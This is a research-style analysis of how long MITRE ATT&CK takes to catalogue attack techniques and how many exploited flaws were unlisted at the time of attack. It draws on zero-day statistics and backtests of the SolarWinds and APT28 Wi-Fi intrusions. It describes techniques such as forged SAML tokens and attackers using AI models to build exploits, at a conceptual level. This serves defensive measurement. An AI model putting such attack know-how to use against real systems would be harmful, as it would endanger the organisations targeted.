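| Giving an account extra roles in a container cluster | Version 14, October 2023 | 2023 | 9 at most |
| Rearranging a victim's hierarchy of cloud accounts | Version 16, October 2024 | 2022 | 22 to 33 |
| Leaving selected files out of an attack's encryption | Version 18, October 2025 | January 2024 | 21 |
| Changing the firewall on a router or similar device | Version 18, October 2025 | March 2025 | 7 |
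| Hiding code in invisible Unicode characters | Version 19, April 2026 | April 2025 | 12 |
| Querying public AI services | Version 19, April 2026 | February 2024 | 26 |

The median lag is 16.5 months, midway between the fifth and sixth values, 12 and 21. The uncertain dates don't affect it. The lags range from about five months, possibly less in the container case, to 116 months, nearly ten years.

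For three of the ten entries, a changelog shows the version in which the entry first appeared. For example, MITRE's *ATT&CK Changes Between v13.1 and v14.0* lists the container roles entry as new. For the other seven, the version is inferred from the dates on which MITRE retrieved the entry's references. The safe mode entry has a reference that MITRE retrieved in June 2021, which suggests that the entry first appeared in version 10, the next release. An entry may have missed the next release and appeared in the one after, which would make its true lag about six months longer.

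These ten are a convenience sample, and a different choice would move the median. For example, the table leaves out Email Spoofing, which seems to have got its own entry in version 17, in April 2025. The earliest campaign report MITRE cites for it is from April 2024, which would make the lag 12 months, but that figure means very little because people have forged sender addresses for decades. Including it would lower the median to 12 months.

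The table also omits two sub-techniques from version 8. For AS-REP roasting, which gives an attacker material for cracking the passwords of certain Windows accounts, MITRE cites a researcher's article from January 2017. For ARP cache poisoning, which diverts traffic on a local network through the attacker's machine, it cites a paper from August 2003. The gaps are 45 and 206 months, but they are measured from a published description, not a known attack. Including both in the sample would make the median 21.5 months.

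This set of ten suggests a typical lag of one to two years but is too small to support a more precise figure. Even if it were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the median would run from about five months to more than two years.

The release calendar explains only a small part of the delay. Releases are about six months apart, so if MITRE approved a method on the day someone reported it, the method would appear in the catalogue three months later on average. The rest of the delay occurs before approval.

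Part of the longest delay came from ATT&CK's limited scope. The 2014 report is about Ebury, malware that infects Linux servers, and MITRE didn't add Linux to ATT&CK until 2017. Tampering with the audit log then had no entry of its own for about six more years.

The sample is also biased towards short lags, because it contains only techniques that MITRE has listed by now. If a group has used a technique since 2022 and MITRE still hasn't listed it, the lag is already longer than most in the table, but it can't appear there.

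### Where the dates mislead

A program could apply this procedure to every version in minutes, since MITRE's data files record when each entry was created, but the results would be badly wrong, beginning with the change to sub-techniques in 2020. In its notes for that release, MITRE (2020) lists about 200 "new" Enterprise entries and gives a reason for each. In most cases, MITRE had split the behaviour from an existing technique or turned an existing technique into a sub-technique. The list includes PowerShell, Web Shell and Kerberoasting, which ATT&CK already covered. MITRE describes only one entry, Compromise Client Software Binary, as a new technique based on a contribution.

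The restructuring in 2026 reset many dates again. Clear Windows Event Logs counted as new in 2020, when MITRE separated it from Indicator Removal on Host, and again in 2026, when it moved to a new parent. A program that took version 19 as the first listing of the safe mode method would calculate a lag of 76 months instead of 22. To avoid this, a researcher has to trace each revoked entry back to the first one that described the behaviour.

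Entries can also disappear and return. In version 18, MITRE restored Abuse Accessibility Features, a technique for attacks on phones last seen in version 6, after an absence of more than five years. In version 20, it restored Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means, last seen in version 11, after nearly four years. The listing lag and the miss rate need different dates for such entries. The lag should be measured to the original entry, because MITRE knew of the behaviour by then. For the miss rate, a coder who checks a phone intrusion from 2024 has to record that neither technique was in the catalogue that year.

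Some additions to ATT&CK reflect a change of scope rather than new behaviour. In April 2019, MITRE added the tactic Impact, with 14 techniques for attacks that damage data or put systems out of action. Attackers had been doing both for many years, but ATT&CK hadn't covered them. Version 14 added Financial Theft and Voice Phishing after what MITRE calls a minor change of scope. Version 12 extended Indicator Removal to cloud services, and MITRE's *ATT&CK Changes Between v11.3 and v12.0* shows a new sub-technique under it for clearing mailbox data. Counting such entries as late discoveries produces enormous lags that reflect MITRE's remit more than how quickly it notices techniques. But leaving them out overlooks defenders who needed those entries and didn't have them, so it is best to report them separately.

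Lag is also hard to measure for the cloud techniques that MITRE added in October 2019. MITRE said that a lack of public incident reports had made the work hard, and that the ideas for techniques came from "almost 100% community contributions". For some of those entries, there may be no public report of an attack from before the listing. The references then can't show whether the lag was long, because victims kept quiet, or negative, because contributors described the method before anyone used it.

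MITRE's version numbers are an unreliable way to detect changes of scope automatically. Under rules it introduced in 2018, MITRE raises the first digit of an entry's version number when the entry's name or scope changes, and the second digit for smaller edits. But in version 19 of the catalogue, the entry on rootkits, which hide malware from the operating system, went from 1.3 to 2.0 although its description stayed the same. The important change was its move from the Defense Evasion tactic to Stealth. A script that treated every such jump as a wider scope would flag a large share of the entries formerly under Defense Evasion.

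Finally, the reports that MITRE cites nearly always come after a technique's first use. A security company may investigate an attack for months before publishing, and that attack need not have been the first of its kind. MITRE chooses references that explain a behaviour clearly rather than the earliest ones. For the parent entry Generate Content, it cites only an undated article on what AI-generated content is, which gives no starting date.

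References also change when MITRE revises an entry. The revoked version of the Linux audit entry cited a 2023 report that its replacement omits. For Impersonation, the same explanatory article is dated March 2023 in the old entry and August 2023 in the new one. Neither change affects the median here, but a researcher with a larger sample should take the earliest date from all versions of an entry, then search outside ATT&CK for older accounts. This can lengthen a lag but not shorten it, so the median of 16.5 months is closer to a minimum for these ten methods than to a best estimate.

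## Measuring missing vulnerabilities from zero-day records

Software flaws are easier to date than ATT&CK techniques. New CVE records appear all the time, each with its publication date, and vendors date their patches. If investigators find traces of an attack that exploited a flaw before those dates, the attackers used a flaw the catalogue didn't yet contain. Zero-days therefore give the best-dated evidence of catalogue gaps, but only at the level of individual flaws.

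### New flaws, listed techniques

Many large firms run their business applications on SAP NetWeaver. Early in 2025, attackers began exploiting a flaw in it, CVE-2025-31324, that let them upload files to the server without logging in. According to Mandiant's yearly report on its investigations, *M-Trends 2026* (2026), they used the flaw to explore the systems and install back doors, including web shells (small programs that let an attacker control a server through a web page). SAP issued a patch in April.

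No public list contained the flaw before SAP disclosed it, but ATT&CK had entries for the behaviour. Mandiant recorded Exploit Public-Facing Application in 27.7% of its 2025 investigations and the sub-technique Web Shell in 14.8%. A coder would mark the initial access step "broader entry only", so it counts as missing only on the strict reading.

The programming mistakes behind zero-days are mostly familiar too. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews the zero-days that Google's threat analysts tracked in 2025. Roughly 35% of them involved errors in handling memory, and flaws that let an attacker insert commands into a database or operating system were common in business appliances exposed to the web. Defenders have known about both kinds of flaw for decades.

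A few cases are harder to classify. One 2025 flaw let an attacker who had already taken over the Chrome browser on an Android phone send a crafted notification to a system process and run code there. Charrier and colleagues say this type of flaw and the route to it "may be new publicly", but they had already seen attackers use the same route with related flaws that already had patches. So even at this middle level of detail, investigators can already know a method that is missing from the public record.

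### What the yearly counts include

Google counted 100 zero-days for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025. It includes a flaw only if attackers exploited it before it was patched, and assigns it to the year it was disclosed. These counts can change later. Google's *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* reported 97 for that year, which has since risen to 100. The 2025 count may well rise too, since investigators keep finding old attacks.

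These are counts of flaws, and one attack can use several, so a count can rise without attackers breaking into more devices. Google's count for mobile devices fell from 17 to 9 and then rose to 15 over the three years. Charrier and colleagues attribute part of the rise to attacks that chained three or more flaws to reach a single goal, and part to researchers recovering whole chains where they had previously found only fragments.

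Many of the 90 zero-days also have little to do with company networks. Forty-seven were in products for end users, such as phones, browsers and desktop operating systems, and 43 were in business software and appliances. For the first time since it began counting, Google attributed more zero-days to companies that sell spyware than to state espionage groups. It attributed only nine to groups that were after money, so the total is of little use to a manufacturer worried about ransomware.

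Some flaws are missing from zero-day records because nobody detected the attacks that used them. Charrier and colleagues found 14 zero-days in edge devices, such as routers and firewalls, which sit between a private network and the internet. They think the true number is higher, because most of these devices can't run the software that detects intruders. Browser flaws fell below 10% of the total, which may be because browsers have become more secure, but also because attackers have become better at hiding.

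Calculating a miss rate requires knowing how many exploited flaws were already public, which a count of zero-days doesn't show. VulnCheck, the company with the broader list of exploited flaws, publishes the share whose first evidence of exploitation dates from the day of CVE publication or earlier. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports a share of 28.96% for 2025, or 256 of the 884 flaws with first evidence of exploitation that year. The share was 23.6% in 2024. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 23.43% for the first half of 2026, or 116 of 495 flaws.

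The fall from 29% to 23% is larger than chance would usually produce in random samples of this size, but these samples aren't random, and the mix of products changed. Website management systems, mostly WordPress plug-ins, made up a third of the flaws in the first half of 2026, more than in earlier periods. The 23% share in 2026 is also almost the same as the share in 2024, so 2025 may have been an unusual year.

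### Before a patch and before a CVE record

Google checks whether attackers exploited a vulnerability before it was patched, while VulnCheck checks whether they exploited it by the day its CVE record was published. The results agree when the vendor publishes the patch and the record together, which doesn't always happen.

| Order of events | Zero-day by Google's definition | Missing from CVE at the time of the attack |
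|---|---|---|
| Attack, then patch and record together | Yes | Yes |
| Record, then attack, then patch | Yes | No |
| Patch, then attack, then record | No | Yes |
| Patch and record together, then attack | No | No |

Only the right-hand column matters for measuring catalogue gaps. In the second row, no patch existed, but a defender could have read about the flaw and switched off the affected product. In the third row, a fix was available, but the catalogue gave no reason to install it.

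VulnCheck's cutoff is therefore better suited to measuring a miss rate, but it includes attacks on the day of publication, some of which came hours after the record. Garrity notes that not all of these same-day cases are zero-days. The cutoff also depends on how soon someone writes a record. VulnCheck itself published the CVE records for 81 of the 884 flaws, and Garrity mentions spending considerable time on records for flaws in camera systems, whose makers often have weak disclosure practices.

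Without those 81, the share would be between 22% (175 of 803), if attackers had exploited all of them before VulnCheck wrote the record, and 32% (256 of 803), if they had exploited none of them that early. A researcher should still count them, because a flaw that attackers use while nobody has written a record is the kind of gap in question. But the share can rise because VulnCheck adds records it had previously omitted, even if attackers' behaviour hasn't changed.

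Google's count is unlikely to include many of these flaws. Charrier and colleagues say that every zero-day in their 2025 data has a patch, so unpatched flaws in abandoned products don't appear.

*Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum, reports on 138 flaws disclosed in 2023 that Google's Mandiant had tracked as exploited. Attackers had used 97 of them before a patch was available and 41 only afterwards. Mandiant doesn't count flaws in products that their makers no longer support as zero-days.

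| Source | Flaws counted | Dividing line | First exploited before the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| matthewnichols | Disclosed in 2023 and exploited | Patch | 97 of 138 (70%) |
| Charrier and colleagues | Disclosed in 2025 and exploited | Patch | 90, with no total given |
| Garrity, full year | First seen exploited in 2025 | End of the day of CVE publication | 256 of 884 (29%) |
| Garrity, half year | First seen exploited in January to June 2026 | End of the day of CVE publication | 116 of 495 (23%) |

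The gap between 70% and 29% comes mostly from the choice of flaws. Mandiant looked only at flaws disclosed in 2023, so its 138 exclude a flaw from 2019 that attackers first used in 2023, while VulnCheck would include it. Some flaws disclosed in 2023 will also be first exploited years later, and each of those will lower Mandiant's share. If there were another 41, the share would fall to 97 of 179, or 54%. VulnCheck also covers far more small products. Neither figure is wrong, but calling either one "the share of exploited flaws that are zero-days" is incomplete without saying which flaws it covers.

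### Why the average time to exploit is not a share

Mandiant also reports that the mean time to exploit, the average gap between a flaw's patch and its first exploitation, fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025. A negative value means that, on average, exploitation began before the patch was released. In the summary *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), who heads Mandiant's consulting business, takes this to mean that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released".

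That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the mean. If attackers exploit one flaw 79 days before its patch and nine others one day after theirs, the mean is minus seven days and 10% of the flaws are zero-days. If they exploit nine flaws ten days before their patches and one flaw 20 days after, the mean is the same, but 90% of the flaws are zero-days.

A few late cases can also greatly raise the mean. Mandiant's mean for 2023 was five days, but it left out 15 flaws that attackers had taken unusually long to exploit. With those included, the mean was 47 days, according to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*.

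Medians are less sensitive to extremes, but they too depend on the list used. VulnCheck's median time from CVE publication to evidence of exploitation was 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) gives a median of five days for 2025, but this is the time from publication until a flaw was added to CISA's much shorter list. Minus seven days, five days and 120 days can therefore all be correct figures for 2025.

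All of these figures depend on the date of the first attack, which is usually the least certain part. In one case, a criminal group that Mandiant links to the extortion brand CL0P stole data from users of Oracle E-Business Suite, a package for running a company's finances and operations. Charrier and colleagues date the start of exploitation to no later than 9 August 2025, weeks before a patch, but also found suspicious activity from 10 July. Counting that activity as exploitation would move the start 30 days earlier.

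For flaws exploited close to the patch date, a small error in dating the first attack can also change the category. CPO Magazine reports that, among the flaws in Mandiant's 2023 data that attackers first used after a patch, 12% were exploited within a day and 56% within a month. Twelve per cent of these 41 flaws is about five. If the first attack on each of those five came two days earlier than anyone noticed, the zero-day share would rise from 70% to 74%. Most such errors date the first attack too late, because investigators can miss an early attack but rarely find one that didn't happen.

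### From flaws to intrusions

A defender would rather know how many intrusions began with an unlisted flaw, and multiplying two published figures seems to put the share at about 9%. Exploits were the way in for 32% of the 2025 investigations in which Mandiant could identify the entry route. About 29% of VulnCheck's exploited flaws for that year had no CVE record before the day of the first known attack.

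This calculation mixes two units. The 32% is a share of intrusions, but the 29% is a share of flaws, and one flaw can serve many intrusions, both before and after its disclosure. The correct calculation is

share of intrusions that began with an unlisted flaw = E × U

where E is the share of intrusions that began with an exploit, and U is the share of those exploit-led intrusions that happened before the flaw had a CVE record. The 29% can stand in for U if every flaw serves exactly one intrusion, but not in general.

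Suppose attackers exploited 100 flaws, 29 of them before a CVE record existed. If each of those 29 was used in ten intrusions in total, and each of the other 71 in one intrusion after disclosure, there would be 361 intrusions. The rows below show how much the share of intrusions can differ from the share of flaws, which stays at 29%.

| Use of each of the 29 flaws | Intrusions before a record | U | E × U, with E at 32% |
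|---|---|---|---|
| One intrusion before, nine after | 29 of 361 | 8% | 2.6% |
| Five before, five after | 145 of 361 | 40% | 12.9% |
| Nine before, one after | 261 of 361 | 72% | 23.1% |

Mandiant groups the activity it attributes to one actor into a cluster. For example, it tracked at least four clusters that probably exploited the SAP flaw, CVE-2025-31324, before the patch, and six more that did so afterwards. A count of flaws like VulnCheck's includes this flaw as a single early case and leaves out the six later clusters. In a count of clusters, 40% came before the patch. The proportion is the same for the Microsoft SharePoint flaw that attackers exploited in July 2025, with at least two clusters before the patches and three after.

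Even the 40% isn't U, because it counts clusters, and a cluster may break into one firm or hundreds. If each of the four early SAP clusters had hit five firms and each of the six later ones 50, only 20 of 320 intrusions, or 6%, would have come before the patch. If the early clusters had hit 50 firms each and the later ones five, the share would have been 200 of 230, or 87%. Mandiant doesn't publish the number of victims before or after the patch.

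The zero-day share depends on whether one counts flaws, events or intrusions. Rapid7's *2024 Attack Intelligence Report* (2024) counts events in which attackers compromised many organisations at once, and finds that in 2023 more of them arose from zero-days than from flaws that already had patches. One such event may account for more victims than dozens of lesser flaws, so zero-days could make up a larger share of intrusions than of flaws. But other attackers exploit the same flaws later, when they are no longer zero-days, which lowers the zero-day share of intrusions.

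The two sources don't cover the same flaws either. VulnCheck's 884 include many in WordPress plug-ins and cameras, while the three that Mandiant saw most often, all zero-days, were in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and SharePoint. The share of early exploitation may well be higher among the flaws Mandiant investigates than on VulnCheck's list, which is another reason not to multiply the two figures.

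At most 32% of the 2025 investigations with a known entry route can have begun with an exploit of a flaw that had no CVE record at the time but received one later. The share would reach 32% only if every intrusion that began with an exploit had come before the flaw's CVE record, which the later SAP and SharePoint clusters make very unlikely. The lower bound is just above zero, because Mandiant investigated attacks from before the patches.

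The Oracle campaign suggests that the true figure isn't negligible. In about 3.2% of its 2025 investigations, Mandiant found GOLDVEIN.JAVA, which the attackers installed after exploiting the Oracle flaw. No other malware appeared more often. If all of those break-ins came before the patch, this campaign alone would put the figure near 3%. But Mandiant doesn't give their dates, and says only that the August exploitation "may constitute" zero-day use. So 3% is a plausible estimate of this campaign's contribution, but not a firm minimum for the overall figure.

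The upper bound of 32% also depends on Mandiant's definition of an exploit, which requires the flaw to have a CVE identifier. This excludes some of the flaws most certain to be missing from the catalogue. For example, a flaw in a firm's own web application may never get an identifier, because no other organisation uses the application. Mandiant counts entry by SQL injection separately, in a category of other routes that makes up 13% of the total. Adding that whole category would raise the upper bound to roughly 45%, but this is far too high, since the category also includes password guessing and tricks that persuade users to run malicious commands.

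All these percentages leave out intrusions whose entry route Mandiant couldn't identify, and zero-days may be overrepresented among those intrusions. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that intruders stayed an average of 393 days in cases involving BRICKSTORM, a back door that spies install on network appliances. Many firms keep logs for only 90 days, so evidence of how the intruders got in is often gone.

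Anyone with access to the case files could replace these bounds with an estimate. For each intrusion that began with an exploit, an analyst would record the date of entry and the date the flaw's CVE record was published. They would then divide the number of intrusions where entry came before publication by the number with a known route of entry. Mandiant presumably has both dates for most of its cases.

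### How long flaws stay unlisted

Two older studies measured how long someone can use or hold a flaw before the public learns of it. Their numbers are out of date, but their designs avoid some of the problems of annual counts.

Bilge and Dumitras, of the security company Symantec, looked for zero-day attacks that nobody had noticed at the time. For *Before We Knew It* (2012), they used records of files that had appeared on 11 million computers worldwide. They started from flaws that were public by then and found the antivirus signatures for malware exploiting them. According to *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013), a later account of the work, they then collected the digital fingerprints of all the files those signatures had caught and searched the older records for each file's first appearance. If a file that exploited a flaw had reached a computer before the flaw was disclosed, that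 was evidence of a zero-day attack.

They found 18 such flaws, and for 11 of them nobody had previously reported a zero-day attack. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and Threatpost's *Zero-Day Attacks Thrive for Months Before Disclosure* reports that they ranged from 19 days to 30 months. The method could find an attack only if it left a file on a monitored computer and somebody later disclosed the flaw, so it would have missed an attack on a router.

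Eleven out of 18 is a strong reason to doubt that any list of known zero-days, including Google's, is complete, although the sample is small and monitoring was better by 2025. The study also found that the number of attacks using a flaw grew by a factor of up to 100,000 after the flaw became public. If successful intrusions had grown in the same way, nearly all of them would have come after disclosure, and U would be close to zero for those flaws. But the study counted attempts rather than successful intrusions, and a spy who uses a secret flaw against a few chosen targets probably succeeds more often than a criminal who tries a public one on everybody. The Oracle campaign also shows that attackers now sometimes exploit a flaw on a large scale before a patch is available.

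*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 report by Ablon and Bogart for the American research organisation RAND, draws on data about 207 flaws from 2002 to 2016 that a private research group had found and written exploits for. Ablon's slides describe the group as a stand-in for a national government. Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017) gives the average life expectancy of a flaw as 6.9 years and the median time to build a working exploit as 22 days. About 40% of the flaws were still unknown to the public at the time of the study.

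If a secret flaw had the same chance of becoming public every year, an average life of 6.9 years would imply a chance of about 13% a year, and half of all flaws would still be secret after 4.8 years. The assumption is crude, since a flaw can also disappear when a vendor rewrites the product, but the estimate shows how slowly the flaws in a private collection would be added to a catalogue.

Bilge and Dumitras's 312 days and Ablon and Bogart's 6.9 years measure different things. Bilge and Dumitras timed actual attacks, but only on flaws that had become public by the end of their study, which biases their figure toward flaws that stayed secret for a short time. Ablon and Bogart studied flaws that a skilled group held, whether or not anyone ever used them in an attack. Their data show that many usable flaws are missing from public lists for years, but not how many intrusions used one, so they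 don't contribute to the estimate of U.

### Flaws found with AI in 2026

AI could change these rates in either direction, since attackers and defenders can both use it to look for flaws. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes was developed with AI. Several criminal groups were planning to use it on a large scale. The exploit was a short Python program that let an attacker with a valid username and password skip the second login check in a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web page.

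The program's long explanatory notes, tidy textbook layout and invented severity score are evidence that AI was involved. Google has high confidence that a model helped find and exploit the flaw, but doesn't think it was Google's own model, Gemini. The program's style is better evidence that a model helped exploit the flaw than that it helped find it, because a person could have found the flaw and asked a model to write the program. To support the claim that a model helped find it, Google argues that the flaw came from a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, a kind of error that traditional scanning tools tend to miss and language models are good at spotting.

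Google informed the tool's maker and thinks it may have stopped the criminals before they used the exploit. If so, the flaw was missing from the catalogue but adds nothing to the intrusion rate. It also wouldn't qualify for Google's annual count, which requires malicious exploitation. Although the flaw was new, ATT&CK already covered the planned method under Valid Accounts and Exploit Public-Facing Application.

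Attackers also use AI on flaws that are already public. Google saw a North Korean group, APT45, send a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known CVEs and test exploits for them. This could lead to many more intrusions while lowering the share that involve an unlisted flaw. Other attackers have experimented with an add-on for Claude that draws on more than 85,000 past vulnerability cases from a Chinese reporting platform. These cases can help the model find unlisted flaws by recognising similar mistakes in new code.

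On the defenders' side, VulnCheck's Garrity combined two public records of flaws found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws, or 1.3%. For all CVEs in the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws was 1.4% of the number of new CVE records. Garrity concludes that AI-discovered flaws are no more likely than others to attract attackers.

The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 14 cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.2%, so the true rate could be anywhere from half to one and a half times the general rate. The count will also probably rise, because many of the flaws were very recent and attackers often take months to exploit a flaw.

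More importantly, the 1,061 flaws were all disclosed, mostly so that vendors could fix them. They don't include flaws that criminals found with AI and kept secret, and they wouldn't have included the one in Google's report if the criminals had kept it hidden. The 1.3% therefore measures how often attackers start using flaws after, or around the time of, an AI-assisted disclosure, not how often AI gives attackers a flaw that the catalogue lacks.

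The number of new CVE records was 45% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10%. If defenders find and publish flaws before attackers find them, a larger share of later attacks will use listed flaws. The fall in VulnCheck's early-exploitation share to 23% would fit this explanation, but six months of data can't separate this effect from that of the change in products.

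Flaws can also be found before they appear in the public catalogue. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, its effort to find software flaws with Claude. Garrity counted only 126 that had become published CVE records by mid-2026, one of which attackers had exploited. Garrity takes the small numbers as a sign that the project was overhyped. A finding isn't necessarily a separate, confirmed flaw, but if even a tenth of the rest are, more than 2,000 flaws were known to their finders and missing from the catalogue. Attackers with similar models could find some of the same flaws before the records appear.

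## Checking past intrusions against the catalogue of their date

In a backtest, a researcher takes past intrusions, finds the version of ATT&CK that defenders had at the time, and checks every reported step against it. Of the three approaches, only this one can produce a step rate and an intrusion rate, because only it starts from a set of intrusions. Revision dates show how late entries arrive, and zero-day records show how many flaws attackers exploit early.

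### The procedure

1. Choose the intrusions by a rule fixed in advance, so that nobody can pick them for being interesting.
2. Look up the ATT&CK version that was current when each intrusion took place.
3. List the reported steps.
4. Find out when each matching technique got its entry.
5. Give each step one of the three verdicts (own entry, broader entry only, no entry), then work out the rates.

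A first check could be done by hand using ATT&CK's own pages. MITRE keeps a page for each "campaign", its term for intrusion activity over a set period with common targets and goals, and counts 61 campaigns in version 20. Each page gives the dates of the first and last known activity and lists the techniques the attackers used, with a sentence on each. Technique pages give a creation date. A workable sample could be chosen by sorting the campaigns by starting date, dropping those from before January 2018, when the version history begins, and taking every fifth. This excludes cases such as the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, because no archived catalogue exists to check them against.

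An entry's creation date is the day MITRE wrote it, but the public does not see the entry until the next release. For three of the techniques described below, that release came between 24 and 56 days later.

Technique numbers also change, as they did in the 2026 restructuring. MITRE's page about a Russian intrusion through a neighbour's Wi-Fi, last edited in March 2025, lists firewall tampering as T1562.004. Its SolarWinds page, edited in July 2026, lists the same behaviour as T1686. A program that searched an old version of the catalogue for T1686 would wrongly report that technique as missing. The risk is greatest with downloadable data. MITRE's *C0017*, a technique list for a campaign against US state governments in 2021 and 2022, uses the numbering of version 19.

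The archive can also make a technique seem to have been listed earlier than it was. MITRE's version history has a single row for 27 October 2020 to 28 April 2021, labelled 8.2 after the last small update in that period. Small updates don't usually add techniques, but this one did. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1606.002 SAML Tokens*, a mapping based on version 8.2, includes a technique that MITRE didn't write until mid-December 2020. Anyone who checked an intrusion from November 2020 against the archived version would find that technique and wrongly mark the step as listed at the time.

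The count below is an original calculation. It covers only two campaigns, SolarWinds and the Wi-Fi intrusion, both famous for unusual methods, so it is far too small and selective to represent intrusions in general. It shows how the procedure works and how much the answer depends on the choices made in applying it.

### SolarWinds and the forged login tokens

In 2019 Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, began an operation against SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their networks. The SVR's hackers, whom security companies call APT29, inserted a back door named SUNBURST into Orion during the build process, and SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it out as a normal update. The security company FireEye disclosed the operation in December 2020 in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global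 Victims*, which reported victims in North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East. The US government put the number of affected customers at about 18,000, according to MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise* (2023), though the hackers later explored the networks of far fewer.

ATT&CK already listed this way in, as Supply Chain Compromise, but it had no entry for how the group later moved from victims' own networks into their cloud accounts.

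Many organisations let staff use services such as Microsoft 365 by signing in once on the organisation's own server. The server issues a SAML token, a signed statement of who the user is, and the cloud service trusts the signature. At some victims, APT29 stole the private key used to make those signatures. It could then forge tokens for any user, and the cloud service would accept them without a password or a second login check. Security MEA's *Mandiant highlights techniques used by UNC2452 to target victims* lists this method, also known as Golden SAML, as one of four that Mandiant had seen this group and others use to reach Microsoft 365. In another, the attackers added an identity provider they controlled to the victim's list of trusted providers.

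A coder must judge three steps. Stealing the key had its own entry, Private Keys. Presenting a false token to a cloud service fell under a broad entry, which MITRE's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* (2020) dates to 30 January 2020. Making the token had no entry. The closest entries covered stolen tokens, and MITRE treats forgery as different because the attacker creates a new token instead of taking an existing one. Forged tokens also look different to a defender, and MITRE suggests looking for logins that have a valid signature but lack the earlier login events that should have produced it.

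MITRE's *Forge Web Credentials* (2020) dates the SAML entry to 17 December 2020, four days after FireEye's disclosure. MITRE created the companion entry for forged web cookies on the same day. The security company CyberArk had published the SAML method in 2017, so the technique was public for about three years before MITRE catalogued it.

MITRE's campaign page for SolarWinds has 71 technique and sub-technique entries. Checked against version 8 as it stood before the disclosure, at least four had no entry of their own:

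| Step | Later entry | Closest entry in version 8 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making false SAML tokens | SAML Tokens | None for forgery | No entry |
| Making a false cookie to get past the second login check on webmail | Web Cookies | None for forgery | No entry |
| Deleting the records of its email exports | Clear Mailbox Data | Indicator Removal on Host | Broader entry only |
| Giving its servers names that matched the victim's own | Hide Infrastructure | Masquerading | Broader entry only |

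MITRE added Clear Mailbox Data in version 12, nearly two years after the disclosure. It probably added Hide Infrastructure (T1665) later, because it numbers new techniques in roughly ascending order and T1648 was new in version 12.

Four more steps were probably unlisted. APT29 registered its own devices to victims' accounts, downloaded source code from code repositories, changed which login servers a victim's cloud service trusted, and tested for an internet connection. MITRE seems to have added a separate entry for each between December 2020 and April 2022. Version 8 had a broader entry that could plausibly cover each step, though the match is weak for the change to trusted login servers.

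A few recent creation dates seem to reflect reorganisation of the catalogue, so this count ignores them. MITRE only renumbered three entries for disabling security tools, logs and firewalls in 2026. It now files the group's check of free disk space under Local Storage Discovery, an entry created long after the attack. System Information Discovery already covered such checks, so the new entry was probably split from it. Counting it as a gap would add one to the total.

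The strict step rate for SolarWinds is therefore between 4/71 and 8/71, or 6 to 11%. The lenient rate is 2/71, or 3%, but it depends on how the coder divides the attack into steps. If making a token and using it count as one step, the broad entry for using it covers both actions. The same is true of the forged cookie, so the lenient rate would then fall to zero.

Using version 8 throughout probably overstates how much the catalogue covered at the time. MITRE dates the group's first activity to August 2019, when version 5 was current, and gives no date for most individual steps. CyOTE (2025), a case study from Idaho National Laboratory's programme on industrial cyber security, follows an American energy provider that downloaded the infected update in March 2020. Version 6 was current then and had no sub-techniques, so that victim's first step can't be checked at the sub-technique level.

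The number of steps is even less settled than the number of gaps. Recorded Future (2020), a threat intelligence company, compared vendors' mappings of the operation and found large differences. FireEye's report listed seven techniques and ten sub-techniques, while one from Microsoft five days later listed four techniques and six sub-techniques. CyOTE identified 18 techniques in 19 steps, using ATT&CK's separate catalogue for industrial systems. A single unlisted technique would be 10% of Microsoft's list and 1.4% of MITRE's 71. The lists differ partly because each company had seen different evidence when it wrote, and partly because they labelled the same events differently.

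### The intrusion through a neighbour's Wi-Fi

Early in 2022 APT28, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence, wanted access to an American organisation that worked on Ukraine. It first tried common passwords on the organisation's public login pages, and some worked. According to United Nations University's description of the attack, a second login check kept the group from using those passwords over the internet. The office Wi-Fi accepted the passwords without a second check, but the hackers were thousands of miles away.

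They solved this by breaking into other organisations near the target. In those networks they looked for a computer with both a wired connection and a wireless card. Once they controlled one, they switched on its Wi-Fi and joined the target's network. According to CyberInsider's *Russian hackers APT28 breached U.S. company using nearby WiFi*, the security company Volexity noticed unusual activity at the target in February 2022 and published its account in November 2024.

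MITRE's *Wi-Fi Networks* (2025) was the first entry to cover this route specifically. MITRE created it on 25 February 2025, and *April 2025 Enterprise Updates* (2025) lists it as an addition in version 17. The listing lag was about 38 months from the first known activity, but only about five of those months came after the intrusion was publicly reported.

The lag more than doubles if the technique is described more broadly as breaking in over Wi-Fi. Field Effect's *Fear thy neighbors they could be APT 28* notes that Dutch authorities disrupted a team from the same Russian service in April 2018. The team had travelled abroad to hack targets through their Wi-Fi in person. Breaking in over Wi-Fi was therefore public knowledge seven years before MITRE gave it an entry, which covers both the in-person method and the remote one through a neighbour's computer. Only the remote method may have been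 new. Field Effect says this case may be the first report of it, but thinks APT28 and others had probably used it before without anyone reporting it.

MITRE's *APT28 Nearest Neighbor Campaign* (2025) has 18 entries, which a coder should check against version 10. Wi-Fi Networks is certainly missing from that version. Wi-Fi Discovery, which covers the group's search for wireless networks within range, is probably missing too, since MITRE seems to have added it in 2023. The strict step rate is therefore 1/18, or 2/18 if Wi-Fi Discovery is missing. The lenient rate is zero because broader entries existed at the time for both steps. Valid Accounts covered logging in to the Wi-Fi with a stolen password, and System Network Configuration Discovery covered the search.

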